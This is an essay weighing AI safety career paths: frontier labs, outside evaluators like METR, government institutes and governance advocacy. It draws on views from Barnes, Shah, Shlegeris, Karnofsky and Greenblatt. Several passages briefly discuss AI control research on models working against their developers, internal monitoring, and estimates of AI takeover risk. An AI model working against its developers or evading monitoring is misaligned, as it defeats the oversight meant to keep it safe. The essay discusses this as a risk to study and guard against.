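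Outside evaluators had a weaker position in early 2025 than many people assumed. In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes said she wouldn't describe anything METR had done so far as meaningful oversight. Its staff had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no formal permission to warn anyone if a model worried them. Some labs wanted METR to promise to test every model so that the labs could say someone had tested them. Barnes was more interested in placing an evaluator on a company's testing team, or having the company run the tests and defend its write-up to an outsider. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to the second idea.

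She also wanted employees to see what their company had given METR, so they could check that it was accurate. An outside evaluator can't do this check, but a company researcher could do it in an afternoon and wouldn't need political skill.

Geoffrey Irving did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In an interview written up by Tom Reed, he said there are probably fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down, including the labs' chief executives and the leaders of a few countries. He also said that none of the chief executives wants to hear the argument for slowing down alone. If he is right, a government expert who briefs a national leader may be closer to a strategic decision than most lab staff. Government institutes also can't match the labs' pay,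 which makes recruiting harder, so a good technical person may be unusually valuable there.

### Where to do alignment research

Barnes approves of joining a company to do institutional politics or to install safety measures, but she thinks people who want to advance alignment research in general should work outside one. They can share results and collaborate more easily there, and a lab will more easily adopt a technique that doesn't come from a competitor.

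Barnes thinks it plausible that Redwood Research, with only a handful of people, produces about as much alignment research as all the major companies combined. She said that companies tend to favour work that helps release the next model, and that an extra researcher adds less where there are already many. Results also have to get past reviewers who may want a blog post to sound more optimistic. She acknowledged that she sees more of Redwood's work than the companies', and she was also hiring for METR.

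Rohin Shah is much more positive about the companies. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, he thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence on what is done technically to make AI systems safe. Shah runs one of those teams, and it was hiring for a few positions.

When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah chose Redwood's work on AI control, the study of safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its developers. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a better way to judge whether the monitoring would work, partly by separating the models a company can trust from those it can't. Shah expects DeepMind to rely on arguments of this kind in the medium term to show that it can safely use Gemini inside the company.

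So Barnes and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Redwood developed the method outside the labs, and DeepMind needs its own staff to make it work on Gemini. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, describes the same pattern across most of the promising lines of safety research, which began outside the labs and were taken up by them after showing some promise. A new recruit usually speeds up an existing project and has little freedom to start one.

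The advantage of working inside a lab is a shorter route from a result to a product. An outside researcher has to hope that someone at the lab reads the paper, is impressed and changes what they are doing. Inside, part of a manager's job is to convince other people that the work matters, although according to the post this doesn't always happen.

The number of safety staff a company already has should affect the choice too. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris said he usually advises safety researchers against leaving a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He thought one more person would help much less with installing safeguards at Anthropic, where many others would do that work anyway. Far more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the teams can hire. A researcher with offers from two labs might therefore do more good at the one with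 the smaller team, provided that lab will let them get anything done.

### How much more insiders know

People often cite access to information as a reason to join a frontier AI company. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Shlegeris tried to estimate the value of this information. He guessed that a job at a frontier company would be as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later. His guess was close to the median answer from the company staff he had asked, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

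In his view, the most useful private information is about safety work. Insiders know much more than outsiders about how a company trains a model's character, what goes wrong and how the company responds. They can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misalignment, which isn't exactly secret but is hard to judge from outside. He thinks secrets about model design have mattered least.

Early knowledge of what models can do was more valuable when companies waited longer to release them. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. When Shlegeris wrote, competition was pushing companies to release models sooner. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models may since have lengthened the delay before release again.

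The estimate is for Shlegeris, who talks to lab researchers all the time. Someone with no friends at the labs would learn a lot more by joining one than he would. The estimate also leaves out the use of unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, which matter a great deal for some experiments. Shlegeris works outside the labs, so it suits him to conclude that he isn't missing much.

A gap of 2.5 months also covers more progress when AI is improving faster. When Barnes gave her interview, METR had found that the tasks leading models could complete half the time were doubling in length about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks become about 28 per cent longer in 2.5 months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make them about 62 per cent longer over the same period. Shlegeris expects companies to become most secretive when the information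 matters most.

For now, someone who would join a lab mainly to find out what is going on could probably learn most of it by making friends at a few labs and waiting until spring.

### Karnofsky's case for Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, he told Wiblin that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in three ways that are much harder for anyone else. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can build a reputation for responsibility, which pressures competitors that want to hire the same people. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave in real use.

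Karnofsky compared the first of these with campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners funded by his organisation persuaded grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Changing the law might have achieved more, but it was far harder. A company would often agree after ten people protested. He thought companies had kept about half of these promises, perhaps more. The method worked only because the change was cheap, so someone first had to develop a standard that companies could afford. He thinks AI needs a huge amount of similar work. Much of it is engineering, which suits people who don't want to argue with executives.

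Critics say Anthropic makes the AI race worse by taking part in it. Karnofsky replied that most other companies don't want to slow down. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

That argument looks weaker than it did. Altman has since told OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic has delayed a model on its own without leaving the race. A promise to slow down if others do is easy to make, so Karnofsky may still be right about what the companies would actually do. But researchers shouldn't assume that nobody else would slow down.

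Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and so has a large financial stake in the company. He said this was one of his reasons for joining, because a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. Most researchers, however, still have their neutrality and would lose some of it by joining. Karnofsky doesn't think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should go to Anthropic.

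### Reasons to stay away

Some people who advise engineers on these careers think nobody should take any job at a frontier lab. They argue that the labs mainly produce more capable AI, and that their safety research either makes the next model easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to build it. They also argue that a slightly safer product doesn't help much, because no lab has a workable plan for controlling machines much smarter than people.

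They also doubt the usual reasons for joining. A researcher who hopes to raise the alarm may not be senior enough to see the most important evidence. The researcher can probably raise it only once, since the company will keep them away from sensitive work afterwards, and so they may wait too long for proof that would convince an outsider. A lab is also not a good place to build research skills, because anyone who can get hired for machine-learning research there is probably good enough to do valuable research elsewhere.

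These arguments are strongest against joining a lab in the hope of changing its strategy. They are weaker against joining to install safeguards, since some safeguards have reached products and made those products harder to misuse. The value of this work depends partly on whether today's methods can be improved as models get stronger. Shah thinks researchers can spot most problems a model or two ahead and fix them with fairly normal machine-learning research. Someone who thinks those methods will suddenly stop working has much less reason to join his team.

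80,000 Hours says "it's complicated", but recommends some jobs at the labs, mainly in technical safety, governance, safety policy and information security. It advises against most of the others, from scaling up models to marketing, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed. It says the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, though it can be a bonus.

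80,000 Hours isn't convinced that taking a harmful job does no extra harm just because someone else would otherwise take it. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. The same reasoning strengthens the case for taking a safety job, even when many people apply.

It advises employees to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to leave. It also mentions secondhand accounts of labs suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. An employee who wants to criticise the company should still spend nearly all their working time doing their job well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer.

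80,000 Hours last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, and parts of it are out of date. It treats post-training, the work done after a model's initial training, as less likely to speed up the most powerful AI. Since then, as Shlegeris points out, training models to reason through problems has become very important to what they can do, and much of that happens in post-training, so jobs there now need closer scrutiny. 80,000 Hours also has connections to people on one side of the argument. Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, and Shah gave feedback on the article.

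Personal qualities matter more at a lab that cares less about safety. Nanda recommends experience, independence and diplomacy for staff there, and 80,000 Hours favours people who are less sensitive than average to money and social pressure. It asks for good social skills only if the job depends on persuading others, so almost all safety staff at a careless company would need them, while many engineers at DeepMind would not.

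### Whether political will matters more

Most of these advisers recommend something close to their own job. That could be bias, though they may have chosen the job for the reasons they now give. Shah is a partial exception. He told Wiblin that if he had to change career, one of his top two choices would be finding ways to speed up AI governance. He expects AI to help safety researchers about as much as it helps the people building more capable models. He is less sure it will help governments keep up, partly because he doubts people who work on governance will want to use it.

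Others go further and argue that political will is now the main thing missing. Companies already know of many safety measures they aren't using, so inventing another may achieve less than getting governments to require the ones that exist. Many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so officials need to hear the same warning several times from people who don't work together.

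Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much the chance of an AI takeover might depend on political will. He puts the risk at about 45 per cent in his "Plan D", which is roughly today's world, with about ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He initially put it at about 7 per cent in "Plan A", in which countries reach and enforce a strong international agreement and slow development down.

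Those figures are one researcher's judgement. They depend on misaligned AI being very dangerous by default, which Shah doubts, and on people using the extra time to do safety work, since slowing down doesn't by itself make a model safer. The 7 per cent figure also depends on a nearly ideal agreement. Greenblatt's more recent estimate for Plan A is about 19 per cent, so the plan would still cut the risk by more than half.

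He worked on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. One reader objected that it seems to assume politicians will see AI much as the safety community does by 2028, a change that advocates would have to bring about.

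Greenblatt's estimates cover how much safer the world might be with an agreement, but not how much one person can do to bring it about. Suppose an advocate raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be a remarkable effect for one person. The two plans differ in risk by 26 points, so the advocate would reduce the overall risk by 0.026 points. An engineer could do slightly more by installing a safeguard that lowered the 45 per cent risk to 44.97. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, so the estimates can't show which job is better.

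Technical researchers seem to be needed both inside AI companies and outside them. Plan D relies on about ten people in each company, and the risk would presumably be higher without them. The field also needs more people who can explain the danger to officials, and a researcher whom officials see as independent is well placed to do it. People who say that political will is the bottleneck are right about this need, though they often work in advocacy and would gain from a shift in funding.

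### Three people choosing a job

Ruth is a strong researcher who dislikes meetings. She would fit in at a lab where someone like Shah presents the team's results, but she should first check that the lab has such a person. At the interview, she could ask which recent finding changed a decision and who presented it to the decision-makers. If nobody can think of one, her work may not reach anyone outside her own team.

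Ruth should also ask whether her experiments need a lab. If she wants to study how deception develops during the training of the largest models, they probably do. If she wants to compare ways of monitoring a model, she can use one whose weights anyone can download. Barnes used to worry about companies releasing such models, but now thinks the releases have been clearly good so far because of the safety research they made possible. One commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* said that a lab's systems allow bigger experiments but can make small ones more annoying to run. If Ruth doesn't need a lab's models or computing power, she should probably work outside a lab, where she can publish freely and any company can use the results.

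Dan has spent ten years changing large codebases without breaking them. He has the strongest case of the three for joining a company, and Barnes and Shah would encourage him to do so. He will have to ask other teams what worries them, but he doesn't need to be charming.

A manager may ask a safety researcher to help train the company's next model when a deadline is close, because the skills used to install a monitor would also speed up that work. Before starting, the researcher could agree in writing what they will work on, and keep enough savings to leave if it changes. A researcher who is better at engineering than at politics might help most at a lab with few safety engineers, but only if staff there can install safety tools without long internal lobbying. Otherwise they would spend their time on politics, and would do better at DeepMind or Anthropic.

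Leila is a good researcher who is even better at getting people to agree. Barnes would probably approve of her joining a lab, as long as she is willing to make persuasion most of her job. She shouldn't expect to influence strategy in her first year. She would first need to produce good research so that people trust her judgement, then gradually replace experiments with meetings. She would add less at a lab that already has people like Shah and Dragan than at one where nobody does this work.

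She also has the best reason to consider working outside the companies. A government institute needs people who understand the models and can explain them to a minister, and few researchers can do both. An outside evaluator needs someone to keep pressing the companies for access, since Barnes found them reluctant to give it.

The order in which Leila takes these jobs may matter. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former lab staff, especially those who still own shares in the lab. Irving's career shows that a researcher can move from the labs into government. Still, if Leila likes both options equally, she should probably start with the government or the evaluator, because a lab is unlikely to hold that against her later.
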